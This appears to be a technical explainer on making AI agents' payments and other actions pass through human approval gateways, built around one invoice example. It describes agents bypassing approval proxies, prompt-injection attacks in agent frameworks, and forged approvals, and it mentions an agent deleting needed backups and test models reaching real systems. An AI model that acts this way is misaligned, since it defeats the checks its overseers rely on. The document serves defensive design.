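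A proxy on the agent's computer, such as HARP's enforcer, lets the firm check approvals for all its tools in one place, but it is hard to stop the agent from bypassing the proxy or tampering with it. *Grimlock* (2026) moves the check out of the application and into the sandbox that contains the agent. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the operating system's core, to force all communication from the sandbox through a guard. The agent's code needs no changes, and rewriting it wouldn't remove the guard, but an attacker who took over the operating system's core could.

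A check placed that low covers more traffic but has less information about what the traffic means. Lecture slides from UT Austin give the example of a program that updates students' grades through Canvas, a course-management system. If the program calls Canvas directly, rules about the agent's tool calls don't apply, because the program never makes a tool call. The operating system can block the connection, but it "cannot tell a right grade from a wrong one". A local payment proxy has the same problem if it can detect only that the agent is contacting the payment service.

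ASU puts the proxy on another host, so an attacker who fully controls the laptop still has to break into a second machine, unless the same administrator password works on both.

The resource can also do the checking. In an example from the Ethereum Improvement Proposals, a smart contract recomputes the digest of an action before performing it, compares the result with the digest in a signed verdict, and marks the verdict as used. A separate guard records the use but never receives the details of the action, so only the contract can make the comparison. This protection doesn't depend on the program that submitted the transaction being honest.

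Bybit's wallet also had a check in the resource, and the check worked. But the signers had approved a change to the contract's own program, so the table lists the people who can change the code among the weaknesses. Most firms can't put a check in the resource anyway. A bank decides what its ledger checks, and it won't run a customer's code there.

### Dividing the agent into parts

An easier approach is to divide the agent. One component reads untrusted text but cannot act, and a second can act but receives only what the first passes on. Lazer, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks*, tested this arrangement in LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw, four open-source frameworks for building agents. All four ran the same small model, GPT-4o mini.

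In one experiment, a decoder with no access to files received an instruction in Base64, which disguises text as letters and digits. The decoder decoded it, and the framework automatically passed the result to an executor that could create files. In LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw, the executor created the file the attacker wanted. LangChain's executor also called the file-creation tool, but a decoding error had changed the file's name. Restricting the decoder's privileges did not stop the attack, because the attacker needed the decoder only to pass on a message.

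In another experiment, a planner could only read a maintenance request, while a separate executor had a simulated command shell. When the request asked for an outbound interactive connection, the planner wrote a command that would have given an outsider control of the machine. The command reached the executor in all four frameworks, where a detector at the execution interface recognised its pattern and blocked the command. This supports checking commands just before execution, although such a detector can stop only patterns it was built to recognise.

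Checks where one component hands work to another were also effective. In one test, the attacker used a project summary to hide a request to read a protected file, and claimed administrative authority for it. Without a check, the privileged agent in every framework read the file and disclosed its contents, but none did when there was a check on whether the sender was entitled to delegate the task.

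In the test closest to human approval, the attacker sent a message containing a forged reviewer's approval, a request number and an authorisation level. Executors that relied on the text accepted it in all four frameworks. All four rejected it when the system required a structured record from the real reviewer and checked the action, filename and request number against that record.

A check inside the agent's program can also be useful. In a further experiment, LangChain's agent adopted malicious shell instructions, but a configured approval step stopped them before they reached the computer. The attacker in these tests could supply text but had not taken over the computer, so they couldn't tamper with the approval step.

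Twelve experiments with one small, ageing model are weak evidence of how often such attacks would succeed today. Lazer and colleagues also wrote some of the protective checks themselves, so the attacks succeeded against those configurations and not against the frameworks as shipped. A newer model might refuse more of the planted instructions, but the firm would then be relying on the model's judgement, which a separate check is meant to avoid.

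### The invoice in ASU's gateway

ASU combines a separate host with a check that doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. The Northfield payment goes through it as follows.

1. The agent sends the gateway a call to the payment tool. It holds only a session token, which lets it make requests. The gateway puts the call into canonical form and adds details such as the user, the session and an expiry time.
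2. The gateway applies the firm's policy, which can allow the payment, refuse it or require approval. Under the default policy, a user's actions need fresh approval once they exceed five actions or $200 in ten minutes, so a payment of £4,200 goes to the bookkeeper. The gateway stores the order and gives the agent an identifier for it. The agent receives no code or approval text that it could use to answer for the bookkeeper.
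3. The bookkeeper opens the approval page on a phone. The gateway sends the page directly to the phone and builds the approval card from the stored order.
4. The bookkeeper approves with a fingerprint or PIN, and the phone's passkey signs a challenge that contains the order's digest.
5. The gateway verifies the signature with the bookkeeper's registered public key. It also confirms that the phone checked the user's identity and that the signature came from the gateway's own site. It keeps the signature as a receipt.
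6. The agent asks again, quoting the identifier. The gateway changes the approval from "approved" to "consumed" in one indivisible step.
7. The gateway executes the order that it stored in step 2.

The agent's second request only triggers the payment. It can't change the payee or the amount, but it determines whether the payment happens and when, within the permitted time. A dishonest agent could obtain the approval, never send the second request, and leave Northfield unpaid.

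Executing the stored copy leaves no time between the check and the payment for anyone to change the order. Lazer and colleagues showed the danger of such a gap by having agents check the path to a harmless report and then read the file. Between the two steps, an attacker redirected the path to a private file. All four frameworks read the private file because they relied on the earlier check, which had been correct when it was made.

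The drawback is that a stored order can go out of date. If Northfield closes its old account after the bookkeeper approves the payment, the gateway will still send the money there. The UT Austin slides add a check between approval and execution to confirm that the underlying data hasn't changed. ASU limits the problem with an expiry time, but if that time is short, the bookkeeper will sometimes have to approve the same payment twice.

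### Who should hold the credentials

Suppose the payment service gives the firm a single access key that works for any payment. If the agent has a copy, it can pay the stranger without contacting the gateway. If the gateway checks the approval and then passes the key to a separate payment program, that program can keep the key and make other payments later. The gateway therefore has to hold the key and use it itself, as ASU's gateway does by default. Kodathala and colleagues describe a similar protocol, SUDP, in which a "custodian" performs the operation on the agent's behalf.

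A proxy that only hides a credential from the agent protects less than one that also checks approvals. human.tech's *For AI Agents* advertises a credential proxy called TAP, which lets an agent use a service by naming a credential it never sees. The company says an agent that has fallen for planted instructions then "has nothing to leak". This helps, but the agent could still ask the proxy to use the credential for the wrong payment. The company's separate requirement that a person approve consequential actions protects against such misuse, but only if the component that uses the credential enforces it.

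Secure hardware has the same limitation. A hardware keystore can sign with a key without letting any program copy it, but by itself it will sign whatever an authorised program sends. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing* (Sambrook, 2026) identifies the main risk as the gap between what the user intended and what the agent tries to execute. For example, a malicious email could lead the agent to request a signature on something nobody authorised. Sambrook's design therefore checks every tool call against the policy, the context and the user's intent.

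human.tech also offers a way to avoid keeping a complete key in one place. In one mode of its wallet, the company's secure hardware and an outside network each take part in producing a signature. Breaking into one of them doesn't give an attacker the means to sign alone. This protects the key, but both parties still need a reliable way to know what the person approved.

In another ASU mode, the gateway issues a short-lived token instead of carrying out the payment itself. The token contains the order's digest, the token's intended recipient, an expiry time and a unique number. The resource verifies the token and accepts that number only once. A payment program could then carry the token to the bank without gaining power over other payments, much as Hardy's compiler would have received a token for one file. This protects the firm only if the bank checks the token against the order, and few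 existing services would do so without new software.

### A boundary that needs an obedient executor

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) argues that gateways alone are inadequate because they don't tie execution to authorisation. In Faramesh, a "governor" converts each proposed action into canonical form and then permits it, refuses it or defers it to a person. The governor signs its decision together with the action's digest and the policy version. The executor is supposed to run an action only when it comes with a valid signed decision.

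Fatmi calls this boundary "non-bypassable" and tested it with 10,000 direct calls to a tool and 10,000 calls through different client software. None succeeded, because the executor rejected every call that lacked a valid decision. But the executor was part of the test equipment, and Fatmi had programmed it to do this. The results are good evidence that an honest executor can enforce the rule, but the tests did not cover an executor that ignores the governor. The design therefore needs endpoints that follow the governor's decisions.

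The reported figures also conflict. Fatmi defines coverage as 1 minus the share of attempts that led to an execution without a valid decision. Coverage was 0.9993 in normal operation and 0.9987 with bypass attempts. By this definition, about 7 and 13 of every 10,000 attempts, respectively, executed without a valid decision, which contradicts the zeros in the bypass tests. Fatmi attributes the gaps to deliberately faulty requests and to probes that never received a decision. The figures may therefore include attempts that the executor rejected, although the definition excludes them.

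As Fatmi points out, though, if the payment service accepts orders from other programs, even a perfect gateway controls only the orders that pass through it. Faramesh relies on the endpoint to cooperate, while ASU by default keeps the credentials away from everyone else. ASU's token mode does both, and looks strongest where the resource can verify tokens and the firm can trust the resource.

### What the proxy costs

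A proxy that holds every credential is an attractive target. Before installing one, the firm may have kept its bank key, email password and file-server password on different machines, but now one break-in could expose them all. He and Yu deal with this risk by assuming that their gate runs on a trusted host and that its keys and root credentials remain secure. A firm could run separate proxies for payments and for email, but it would then have more machines to maintain.

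An attacker who controlled ASU's gateway could pay the stranger without approval. If the attacker also had the key that protects the gateway's log, they could rewrite the log. Forging the bookkeeper's signature would still be difficult, because the signing key is on the phone. An auditor could notice a payment with no matching receipt, but only after the money had gone.

The firm also has to maintain the credentials. When the bank replaces its access key or an administrator leaves, the firm has to update the gateway and make sure no old key remains elsewhere. This work is routine, but a mistake can stop every payment or let the agent bypass the check.

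The computing delay is small by comparison. ASU's gateway typically takes 3.5 milliseconds to respond to a call that needs approval, and Faramesh's governor takes 2.24 milliseconds to reach a decision. Neither figure includes the time for a network connection to another host. He and Yu propose a more elaborate check, in which a panel of AI models judges each change to a cloud system, partly because they consider human review too slow. The panel adds a median of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the risk. Waiting for the bookkeeper to look at the phone will take far longer than anything the proxy does.

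Outages are a bigger problem, because if the proxy fails closed, the firm can't pay anyone while it is down. The *Agent Governance Protocol* from BIAN, a banking industry body, sends each consequential action through six stages, from registering the task to executing it, and stops if any required record is missing or invalid. If each stage worked 99.9% of the time and failed independently, all six would be working about 99.4% of the time. That allows roughly 52 hours of stoppages a year, compared with fewer than nine for a single stage.

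A second gateway would reduce the stoppages but complicate the rule that an approval works only once. If the two gateways kept separate records, the agent could present the same approval to both and Northfield would receive £8,400. They need a shared record that marks an approval as used in one step. A gateway that loses contact with that record has to refuse payments, so the record becomes another possible cause of an outage. Firms will be tempted to keep an emergency password for these outages, which would create a way around the proxy.

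The last drawback of using a proxy is that someone has to program it to interpret each tool's arguments, which the executor can already do. Because ASU rejects unknown arguments, orders that use a new field for tax details will fail until someone updates the gateway's list. If the service keeps the old fields but changes what one of them means, the proxy won't detect the change.

He and Yu describe a mistake that wouldn't show up in a list of arguments. An agent has to free disk space on a database system and finds a folder called "/backups/active/". It takes "active" to mean backups still being written and deletes the contents, but the folder holds the only restore points in use. The command is correctly written, and the agent has permission to run it. A proxy could show the exact path and tie the approval to it, but an approver who didn't know the folder might still say yes. Somebody would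 have to enter the folder's purpose into the proxy beforehand.

### When the executor mishandles an approved order

A perfect proxy controls only what it releases. Even if the gateway sends the payment service exactly the order the bookkeeper approved, a dishonest service can misdirect the money. The gateway's record would show a valid approval and a correctly released order, but not where the money went.

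The proxy can still limit the damage from a dishonest service. If the service can draw on the firm's whole balance, it could empty the account in one act. The firm could instead keep its main balance at a bank that the service can't instruct, and have the proxy transfer £4,200 to a separate payment account after each approval. The service could then steal or misdirect that £4,200 but couldn't reach the rest.

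Tokens tied to one order can give more protection when the executor only passes instructions to a trusted resource. If the payment service swaps in the stranger's account number, an honest bank will find that the order no longer matches the token and refuse it. The service could still lose the order or falsely report that the bank had paid. If the bank itself is the dishonest executor, no component behind it can refuse the payment.

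## Who can still cause the action without a valid approval?

A token tied to one order, or a payment account that holds only £4,200, limits the damage only if the money has to go through the gateway. The firm's payment service also has a website, and the bookkeeper's laptop may hold a saved password for it. An agent that opens the website in a browser can pay the stranger without sending the gateway anything. The gateway would still be working as designed, and its log would show no refused order.

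Someone can also get a bad payment through the gateway by changing the gateway. An administrator who registers a new phone in the bookkeeper's name can use it to approve the stranger's order with a valid signature. Anyone who can update the gateway's software, switch off its checks or recover its credentials may have as much power, but descriptions of the approval process often leave these people out.

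### Routes that miss the proxy

The gateway in *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design similar to ASU, controls only the tools that the agent calls through it. *aiAuthZ* offers three remedies. The weakest is a program that scans the agent's configuration files and reports an error if the agent still has its own shell, file or web tools alongside the gateway's. A stronger one puts the agent on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway. The strongest, which ASU also uses by default, keeps every password and key on the gateway.

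For the Northfield payment, the firm would also have to delete the password saved in the browser. Even then, if the payment service resets passwords by email, the agent can reset the password itself, because it reads the inbox.

Some routes to a payment don't look like payment tools. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) includes source-code repositories, the agent's stored memory and requests to other agents among the routes that a check must cover, and its guarantee doesn't apply to any route the check misses. For example, the firm's agent might ask a colleague's agent, which has its own access to the payment service, to pay the stranger.

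If programmers have to wrap each tool in a check, a tool they forget runs without it, and the omission may go unnoticed. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) recommends having the operating system block every network connection except the one to the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error the first time it tries to connect to anything else, so someone notices and has to fix it.

*ZeroGate* (2026) lists easily forgotten routes, including retries, alternative credentials, programs started from a shell and background workers. It recommends attempting a direct call with the agent's real credentials, then stopping the gate and checking that nothing else can carry out the action. The firm could do this in an afternoon by switching off the gateway and trying to pay Northfield in every way it can think of, though the test would miss any route that nobody thought to try.

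Even the person who built a system can miscount its routes. *Governed MCP* (2026), which places checks on an agent's tools inside an operating system, first claimed that all 123 paths from the agent to the system passed through a check. It withdrew the claim after a later count on the running system found 59 paths, 43 of which passed through one. Isolation can fail in the same way. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models under test had reached the real systems of three organisations. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) attributes this to a misconfigured test.

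### What a graph of the routes can prove

A firm that has listed its routes can at least check the list mechanically. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, a paper from October 2026, starts from the fact that an agent can often produce the same effect in several ways: through a graphical screen, a shell command, an API (an interface for other programs), a script or an MCP tool server. A check on the screen alone won't stop a shell command from changing the same record.

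The method represents the system as a graph. Each point is a program or a component, and each arrow shows where a request can go next. Every route runs from an entry, such as a button or a command, to a sink, where the effect becomes permanent. For a payment, the sink is the bank's ledger. The designer marks certain points as the cut, where the system enforces approval. The graph passes if, for every listed route and every path π from that route's entry to its sink,

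V(π) ∩ Cut ≠ ∅

Here V(π) is the set of points on the path, so the formula requires every path to contain at least one enforcement point. Equivalently, deleting the cut from the graph must leave no path from any entry to its sink.

Suppose the firm lists three routes to the bank's ledger: the agent's payment tool, a shell script and the browser. Only the first two go through the gateway. Deleting the gateway from the graph leaves the browser route intact, so the graph fails the check and the firm knows which route to close. If nobody had listed the browser, deleting the gateway would have left no route and the graph would have passed, even though the agent could still have paid the stranger through the browser.

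The graph is one part of a larger protocol, which converts each request into a standard description of its effect and issues a ticket for it. The ticket works only on the route the system issued it for, because two routes can fill in different defaults, such as the account to debit. If the agent obtains a ticket for the browser form and presents it through the shell, the system cancels the ticket and the agent has to start again. The system checks the request, the permission and the current state of the account again before the effect becomes permanent.

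The paper proves that an agent can't get a forbidden effect through this system merely by sending it along another listed route. The full result depends on nine assumptions. The most important is the first, that the list and the graph correspond exactly to the real system. The others include accurate translation of every click or command into its effect, trustworthy sources for identity, time and account details, and sinks that act in one indivisible step and keep accurate receipts. A dishonest bank would violate the requirement on sinks, so the theorem doesn't cover an untrusted executor. The method also can't determine what an arbitrary shell command will do, so the paper recommends giving the agent a fixed set of typed operations instead of an ordinary shell.

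The theorem does not cover unlisted routes. When the firm discovers one, it has to publish a new version of the list, which invalidates all outstanding tickets. The new version protects later payments but gives no assurance about earlier ones.

The paper's example has 12 kinds of effect and five interfaces, which gives 60 routes through one shared check. Its program rejected all 24 deliberate faults, such as a deleted route or an added connection around the check. The program could detect a deleted route because the design expects one route for every pair of effect and interface, so a deletion leaves a gap. But a sixth interface, or a second command for the same payment, would leave no such gap. The code and data are private, so nobody else can repeat the test.

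### Powers that change the proxy

The graph describes only one version of the system, and whoever produces the next version could add a route that skips approval. The proof assumes that an attacker can't forge the authority to publish the list of routes, but it doesn't cover an administrator who legitimately holds that authority.

The framework that Wu and colleagues published in August 2026 includes these powers in the analysis. It starts from the protected transition, the exact change the analyst wants to explain. For the invoice, this is the bank moving £4,200 from the firm's account to the account named in one particular order. A request, an approval or a command sent to the bank is only a step towards that transfer. "Protected" means that the change matters, and the term applies even if nobody authorised the change.

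A realisation witness is a set of steps and conditions that together bring about the transition, with none that are unnecessary. It can begin with a change to the system, such as installing new software or replacing a key, so the administrator's powers appear in the same list as the bookkeeper's.

The analyst then assigns each step to the trust domain that controls it. Parts under common control count as one domain. Req(*w*) is the set of domains that a witness *w* needs. A group of domains *X* can cause the transition if Req(*w*) ⊆ *X* for at least one witness *w*.

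A minimal sufficient coalition is a group that can cause the transition but could not if any member left. A system can have several, and they can differ in size. For example, one person may be able to make a payment alone, while three others can make it only together.

### The smallest groups that can pay the invoice

The Northfield payment involves four domains that matter here:

- The laptop runs the agent and holds the token that lets it send requests.
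- The bookkeeper includes the person and the phone with the signing key.
- The gateway holds the policy, the stored order and the key to the firm's payment service.
- The administrator registers approvers' phones.

To keep the example small, assume that the bank and the payment service carry out any order the gateway releases, and that the firm has closed every route around the gateway. Assume also, for now, that the gateway runs its software as written.

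In normal operation, the laptop submits the order, the bookkeeper signs it and the gateway, which alone holds the key, releases it. There is no order without the laptop and no valid signature without the bookkeeper, so the only minimal group contains all three.

If the administrator registers a new phone under the bookkeeper's name and signs the order with it, the order passes all the gateway's checks. The laptop, the administrator and the gateway form a second minimal group, which is the same size as the first but excludes the bookkeeper.

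In a small firm, the administrator probably manages the laptop too. The laptop and the administrator then become one domain, which can cause the payment together with the gateway. The original group of three can still cause it, but is no longer minimal because it contains this smaller group.

| What the administrator controls | Minimal groups that can cause the payment |
|---|---|
| None of the other parts | Laptop, bookkeeper and gateway |
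| Registration of approvers' phones | Laptop, bookkeeper and gateway; or laptop, administrator and gateway |
| Registration and the laptop | Administrator and gateway |
| Registration, the laptop and the gateway's software | Administrator |

In the third row, the administrator can cause the action without an accomplice or a break-in. The gateway is in the group because it could refuse the order, but a gateway that runs as written accepts any valid signature from a registered phone. The number of domains in a group is therefore only an upper limit on how many an attacker has to corrupt.

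Wu and colleagues partly deal with this by testing the checking component separately. For the gateway and the administrator, the tests are:

- Can the administrator alter the rule, for example by raising the approval threshold above £4,200?
- Can the administrator alone supply everything that the gateway checks for, including the signature?
- Can the administrator disable the check while payments still go through? Shutting down the whole gateway wouldn't count, because it would only stop payments.
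- Can the administrator avoid the gateway, for example by using the payment service's website?

The gateway is independent of the administrator only if the answer to all four questions is no. A graph of the routes deals only with the last question. Even if every payment route passes through the gateway, the answers to the other three can still be yes.

In one of the framework's examples, a payment needs approval from two of three people. If all three recover lost credentials through the same system, whoever controls that system can supply both approvals, so the two approvers count as one domain. If one help desk can replace any manager's phone, the same would apply to the firm's rule that two of its three managers approve payments above £10,000.

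### Havenlon: from five domains to three

Wu and colleagues also applied the framework to their own company's product. Havenlon's hardware signs messages with a key held in a secure chip, and the protected transition is producing one particular signature. The ordinary route needs five domains. A Linux computer sends the command, a user and an online service each sign it, a component called the Arbiter checks both signatures, and a security component operates the chip.

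The Arbiter checks signatures against stored certificates, which contain the signers' public keys. The authors found that the Linux computer could send a message replacing those certificates. The firmware checked that the message contained a matching digest, which anyone can compute, but the authors found no separate approval or check of the sender's role on this path.

Someone who controls the Linux computer could therefore install two certificates of their own and sign as both the user and the online service. Among the routes the authors identified, this reduces the smallest group that can cause the action without a valid approval to three domains: the Linux computer, the Arbiter and the security component. The command still passes through the Arbiter, so a test that checks only for routes around it would not detect the problem.

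According to the paper, the Linux computer alone remains insufficient because the Arbiter and the security component still have to act. But an attacker may not have to compromise either of them if both do their normal work and a separate lock in the device isn't blocking signatures. This is because, also according to the paper, the Arbiter decides mechanically once it has the right inputs, and after the replacement the Linux computer controls all of those inputs.

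The company that owns the protocol paid for this analysis, which is an unreviewed preprint. The firmware and design documents aren't public, and nobody has independently reproduced the result. The finding about certificates is still fairly believable, since a company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product. The claims that favour the product need more caution. For instance, the five-way division is an assumption, because the analysis doesn't establish that different people control updates and recovery for the Arbiter and the security component. It also leaves open whether a device in use has a route that avoids the Arbiter. The sources it draws on don't settle who controls firmware updates, debugging access or the manufacturer's own powers.

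### The same question for coding agents

The academic study *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) uses minimal groups to compare three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI. It lists 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a credentials file, and identifies which participants could cause each one in each setting of each product.

When Codex was set to ask the user for approval, the agent could still achieve 318 of the 599 listed outcomes alone. It needed the user for another 279, and the remaining two were not possible. Under "Full Access", the agent could achieve all 599 alone.

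OpenCode's "Plan" setting stops the main agent from using the built-in file editor but leaves it with a shell that can change the same files. Without the user, the agent could still achieve the same 537 outcomes as in the ordinary "Build" setting. A user who knew one product could easily misjudge the other, because Gemini's "Plan" setting also removes the shell, which reduced the possible outcomes from 552 by default to 76.

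These figures count possibilities and give every outcome the same weight, so they don't show how often an agent needs approval in daily use or how much of the risk the approvals cover. Chen and colleagues also count a reviewing model as a participant. Adding one to Gemini's default setting raised the average number of participants required for an outcome from 1.86 to 2.84 without involving another person. Under Wu's definition, two models controlled by one administrator would count as a single domain.

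### Registering and replacing an approver's key

Since a new key can remove the bookkeeper from the decision, the firm should treat registering one as a consequential action that needs its own approval. The simplest rule is that the old phone must approve the new one. The administrator then can't register a phone alone, unless they can also change that rule.

Attestation from the phone's manufacturer helps less here, because the administrator's phone is also genuine and could pass the same test as the bookkeeper's. The formal model of Breckenridge and colleagues does not cover identifying the person. Registering in person, at an office where someone knows the bookkeeper, would deal with the identification problem if the firm trusts the office.

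The rule about the old phone also fails when the bookkeeper loses it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how cryptocurrency and financial services recover lost keys, describes several other ways to authorise a replacement, including approval by chosen guardians and a waiting period during which someone can object. It treats who can block a recovery separately from who can approve one. For the firm, a two-day waiting period and a notice to all three managers would give the bookkeeper a chance to stop a false replacement, as long as the administrator doesn't also control the notices.

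Some recovery systems reconstruct the old key, while others move control to a new one. If the administrator can reconstruct the bookkeeper's key, any signature the administrator makes with it looks exactly like the bookkeeper's own. Moving control to a new key at least leaves a visible change that the bookkeeper can dispute.

A firm can't avoid the problem by forbidding replacements, because if the bookkeeper loses their phone and nobody can register another, Northfield doesn't get paid. A longer waiting period makes a false replacement easier to catch, but it also delays every payment that needs the bookkeeper's approval, and the firm will be tempted to let someone skip the wait when an invoice is urgent.

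## How do you know what the executor actually did?

A firm can close every route around its gateway, protect the bookkeeper's key and still lose the Northfield payment at the last step. A dishonest payment service can send the money to a stranger and report that it paid Northfield, so the firm needs evidence that doesn't come from the service.

### Approved, released and paid

The firm would like to establish three things about the invoice, and each needs its own evidence.

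| Claim | Main evidence | What could still have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The bookkeeper approved the order | Signature from the phone | The approval expired, or the gateway refused the order |
| The gateway released the order | Entry in the gateway's log | The payment service lost, changed or repeated the order |
| The bank paid Northfield £4,200, once | The bank's ledger | Someone made the payment through another route, without approval |

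*The EMILIA Protocol* (Schrock, 2026) similarly separates evidence of authorisation, enforcement, and evidence of the outcome. The signed "receipts" that people are now designing for agents' actions mostly concern authorisation. *Authorization Evidence Chains* (Schrock, 2026) lists receipts which attest that an agent could act for someone, that a policy allowed an effect, or that a named person approved an action. The firm could hold all three receipts for the invoice even if Northfield has not been paid.

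A record of failure can mislead too. Wu and colleagues point out that a refusal at one boundary doesn't show that the action never happened, because the same run may include a successful attempt by another route. Similarly, an error message from the payment service doesn't show that the payment failed, because the service may have moved the money and crashed before sending the confirmation.

Wu and colleagues use the term "evidence authority" for the power to produce, certify, preserve or suppress the official account of an operation. They distinguish it from the power to cause the operation, but note that an account can cause a later action that depends on it. For example, a dishonest payment service could pay the stranger and report a failure. The bookkeeper would approve a replacement, the service would pay Northfield this time, and the firm would have spent £8,400 with a valid approval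 for each payment.

### What Stuxnet would have shown the operators

Stuxnet, malware aimed at the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, is the best-known case of a machine being made to misreport its own behaviour. The plant spun uranium gas in fragile centrifuges, in groups of 164 called cascades. Stuxnet took over the plant's executors, which were industrial controllers. These small dedicated computers read the pressure sensors, operated the valves and supplied the figures for the control-room screens.

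Two technical analyses describe an early version of the malware, which someone submitted to a public scanning service in 2007. According to McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, in *Stuxnet 0.5*, the code first waited for the plant to run steadily, which could take about 30 days. It then took 21 snapshots of the controller's input and output values, one second apart. When the attack began, it replayed these values and closed valves on most of the centrifuges. It closed the valves on every centrifuge at both ends of the cascade but on none in the stage where gas entered, so gas kept flowing in but couldn't leave. The code was written to let the pressure reach five times its normal level. Near the end of the attack, it also blocked any changes to the equipment's settings for almost seven minutes.

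Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, likewise found that the code recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and replayed them in a loop. The control-room software got its readings from the controller rather than directly from the sensors, and the malicious code on the controller intercepted those readings before any other software could use them. The screens would therefore have shown the wrong pressure even though they were working correctly. The alarm software and the plant's own control program received the same recording, so a second screen or a more attentive operator would not have helped.

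Even a reading from a different device might have been false. Separate pressure controllers were supposed to open relief valves when the pressure rose too far. Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that the malware changed their calibration so that they would register any pressure as normal. The Langner Group and Symantec, which published the other analysis, disagree about what some of the valves did, but they agree about the replay, which matters most here.

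People often attribute the replay to a later version of Stuxnet, which attacked the speed of the centrifuges. Langner calls this the most common technical misconception about the malware. The later version only suspended the normal control program, so the speed stored in the controller's memory stopped updating. Any screen that read this memory would have shown the last speed from before the attack. Since the centrifuges normally ran at a constant speed, a frozen number would have looked right. It is unclear whether any screen at Natanz displayed these speeds.

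The later attack had one weakness. One of its routines slowed the centrifuges from 63,000 revolutions per minute to 120 and then brought them back up, over 50 minutes. Langner thinks experienced staff in the hall could have heard this if they had taken off their ear protection. The sound would have reached them without passing through the controller.

The analyses establish what the code would do, but not what anyone at Natanz saw. McDonald and colleagues say it is unclear whether the early version succeeded. Langner notes that nobody has published how many controllers were infected, and that the plant's problems in 2009 could have had another cause. Stuxnet is therefore strong evidence that an executor can feed false readings to a screen that works correctly, and that a capable attacker thought this worth building, but it is much weaker evidence of how operators respond.

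The payment service's status page, its confirmation email and the agent's summary of that email are like the control-room screens. All three can match and still be wrong, because each repeats what the service reported.

### What an EP receipt proves

Schrock's draft on EP authorisation receipts (EP stands for EMILIA Protocol) is useful here because it states its own limits in detail. A receipt in the August 2026 version contains:

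- the full order and its digest
- the records that the approvers signed, and their signatures
- a "consumption" record, which states that the approval has been used, and when
- proof that the receipt is in a log
- proof that the approvers' keys are in the organisation's directory

The log proof uses a Merkle tree, in which each digest combines two digests from the level below, up to a single root that the log's operator signs. Anyone who has a receipt and the neighbouring digests can recompute the root and compare it with the signed one. In the draft's example log of 90,210 entries, a receipt needs at most 17 neighbouring digests.

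An auditor can check all this without a network connection if they already have trustworthy copies of the log's public key and the directory's root. They recompute the digests, check the signatures, confirm that whoever proposed the action didn't also approve it, and count the approvals. They also check the log proof and whether the recorded times fall within the approval's validity period. If everything passes, the auditor knows that a key registered under the bookkeeper's name signed this exact order, and that the log's operator signed a tree containing this receipt.

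The receipt doesn't prove that the bookkeeper held the key, because that depends on whoever maintains the directory. It also doesn't prove that the bookkeeper understood the order, that the payment was lawful or that nobody has since revoked the key. Schrock sums up the last point as "Offline verification establishes authenticity, not currency." The date may also be false, because someone who steals the key can sign an order today and date it last month. Only an independent record of the sequence of events, such as an external timestamp, can expose this.

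Most importantly for the invoice, the receipt doesn't prove that the payment happened. The state "COMMITTED" in the consumption record means only that the approval has reached its final state and can't be used again, though a hurried reader could take it to mean "paid". In the draft's example, the record consists of a nonce, the state and a time, with no signature from the executor. The approvers signed before the record existed, so only the log operator's signature covers it.

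The draft allows a separate file to link a receipt to the digest of an outcome, which may be "observed, claimed, or settled". A signed statement from the bank about the debit would be evidence of payment, while a claim by the payment service would only repeat its earlier confirmation in a new format. Schrock warns that including a digest doesn't make the underlying document valid, and leaves other specifications to define the evidence.

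### If the executor keeps the record of use

To enforce single use, the draft relies on a live record at the executor. This works if the executor is honest. A dishonest payment service that keeps the record could do any of the following with the Northfield approval:

- pay Northfield twice and record one use
- pay the stranger and record Northfield's order as used
- record the use and pay nobody
- pay without recording the use, so that the approval still looks available

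In the first three cases, the receipt could be identical to one from an honest service and pass every offline check. In the fourth, there would be no receipt, and the service could reuse the approval, or let it appear to expire and wait for the bookkeeper to sign another.

Schrock divides deployments into three classes. The strongest puts the check in the system that carries out the action, the middle one puts it in a layer in front of that system, and the weakest only produces receipts. The draft says that nobody can bypass the strongest class without controlling the system that acts. An untrusted executor falls under that exception, so a proxy that holds the only credential can be stronger than a check inside the executor. Each receipt is supposed to include its class, but the reference implementation doesn't do this yet.

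If the proxy keeps the record of use, the payment service can no longer reset it or obtain a second release with the same approval. The service can still pay twice if it has its own access to the firm's main account.

Even then, the firm gains some evidence, because the gateway's record shows one release and the bank's ledger shows two payments. The mismatch points to the service or to another route around the gateway. If the service keeps the record itself, it can change the count to match the payments.

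The proxy's record can't show what happened when the service doesn't respond. Suppose the gateway releases the order and the connection drops. Sending the order again might pay Northfield twice, but marking it as failed might leave a real payment unrecorded. The draft requires implementations to treat a timeout as "indeterminate" and not to retry blindly. The gateway could instead ask the bank whether the payment exists. It could also retry safely if the bank acted on each order number only once and the payment service passed the number on unchanged.

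### Checks outside the executor

The most direct check is to read the result back from the resource. After releasing the order, the gateway could log in to the bank with a read-only credential and compare the new debit with the order it stored. It should compare the account number, because the payee's name may be only a label that the payment service supplied. It should also check every debit since the release, because a query about order 1187 alone could return one correct payment and miss a second payment to the stranger.

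The route of this check matters as much as its content, because if the gateway asks the payment service to fetch the bank's records, the service can supply invented ones. Stuxnet's developers anticipated this kind of check. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) describes how the malware altered the code on the controllers and hid the changes from the operator. McDonald and colleagues found that it replaced the library that engineers' computers used to communicate with the controllers, and intercepted the function for reading code back. An engineer who inspected a controller from an infected computer would therefore have relied on the malware for the result.

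A reading can also be genuine but old, like the 21 seconds of pressure values. A bank can prevent this by signing each answer together with a nonce from the gateway, because an old answer would contain the wrong nonce. Signing wouldn't have helped at Natanz if the compromised controller had done it. The sensor itself would have had to sign, and even then someone could have tampered with its calibration.

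Reconciliation is slower but covers more. Someone compares the full bank statement with the approvals and releases for the same period, and so finds payments that never went through the gateway. The combinations point to different faults:

| Approved | Released | On the bank statement | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | One payment to Northfield | The payment went as approved |
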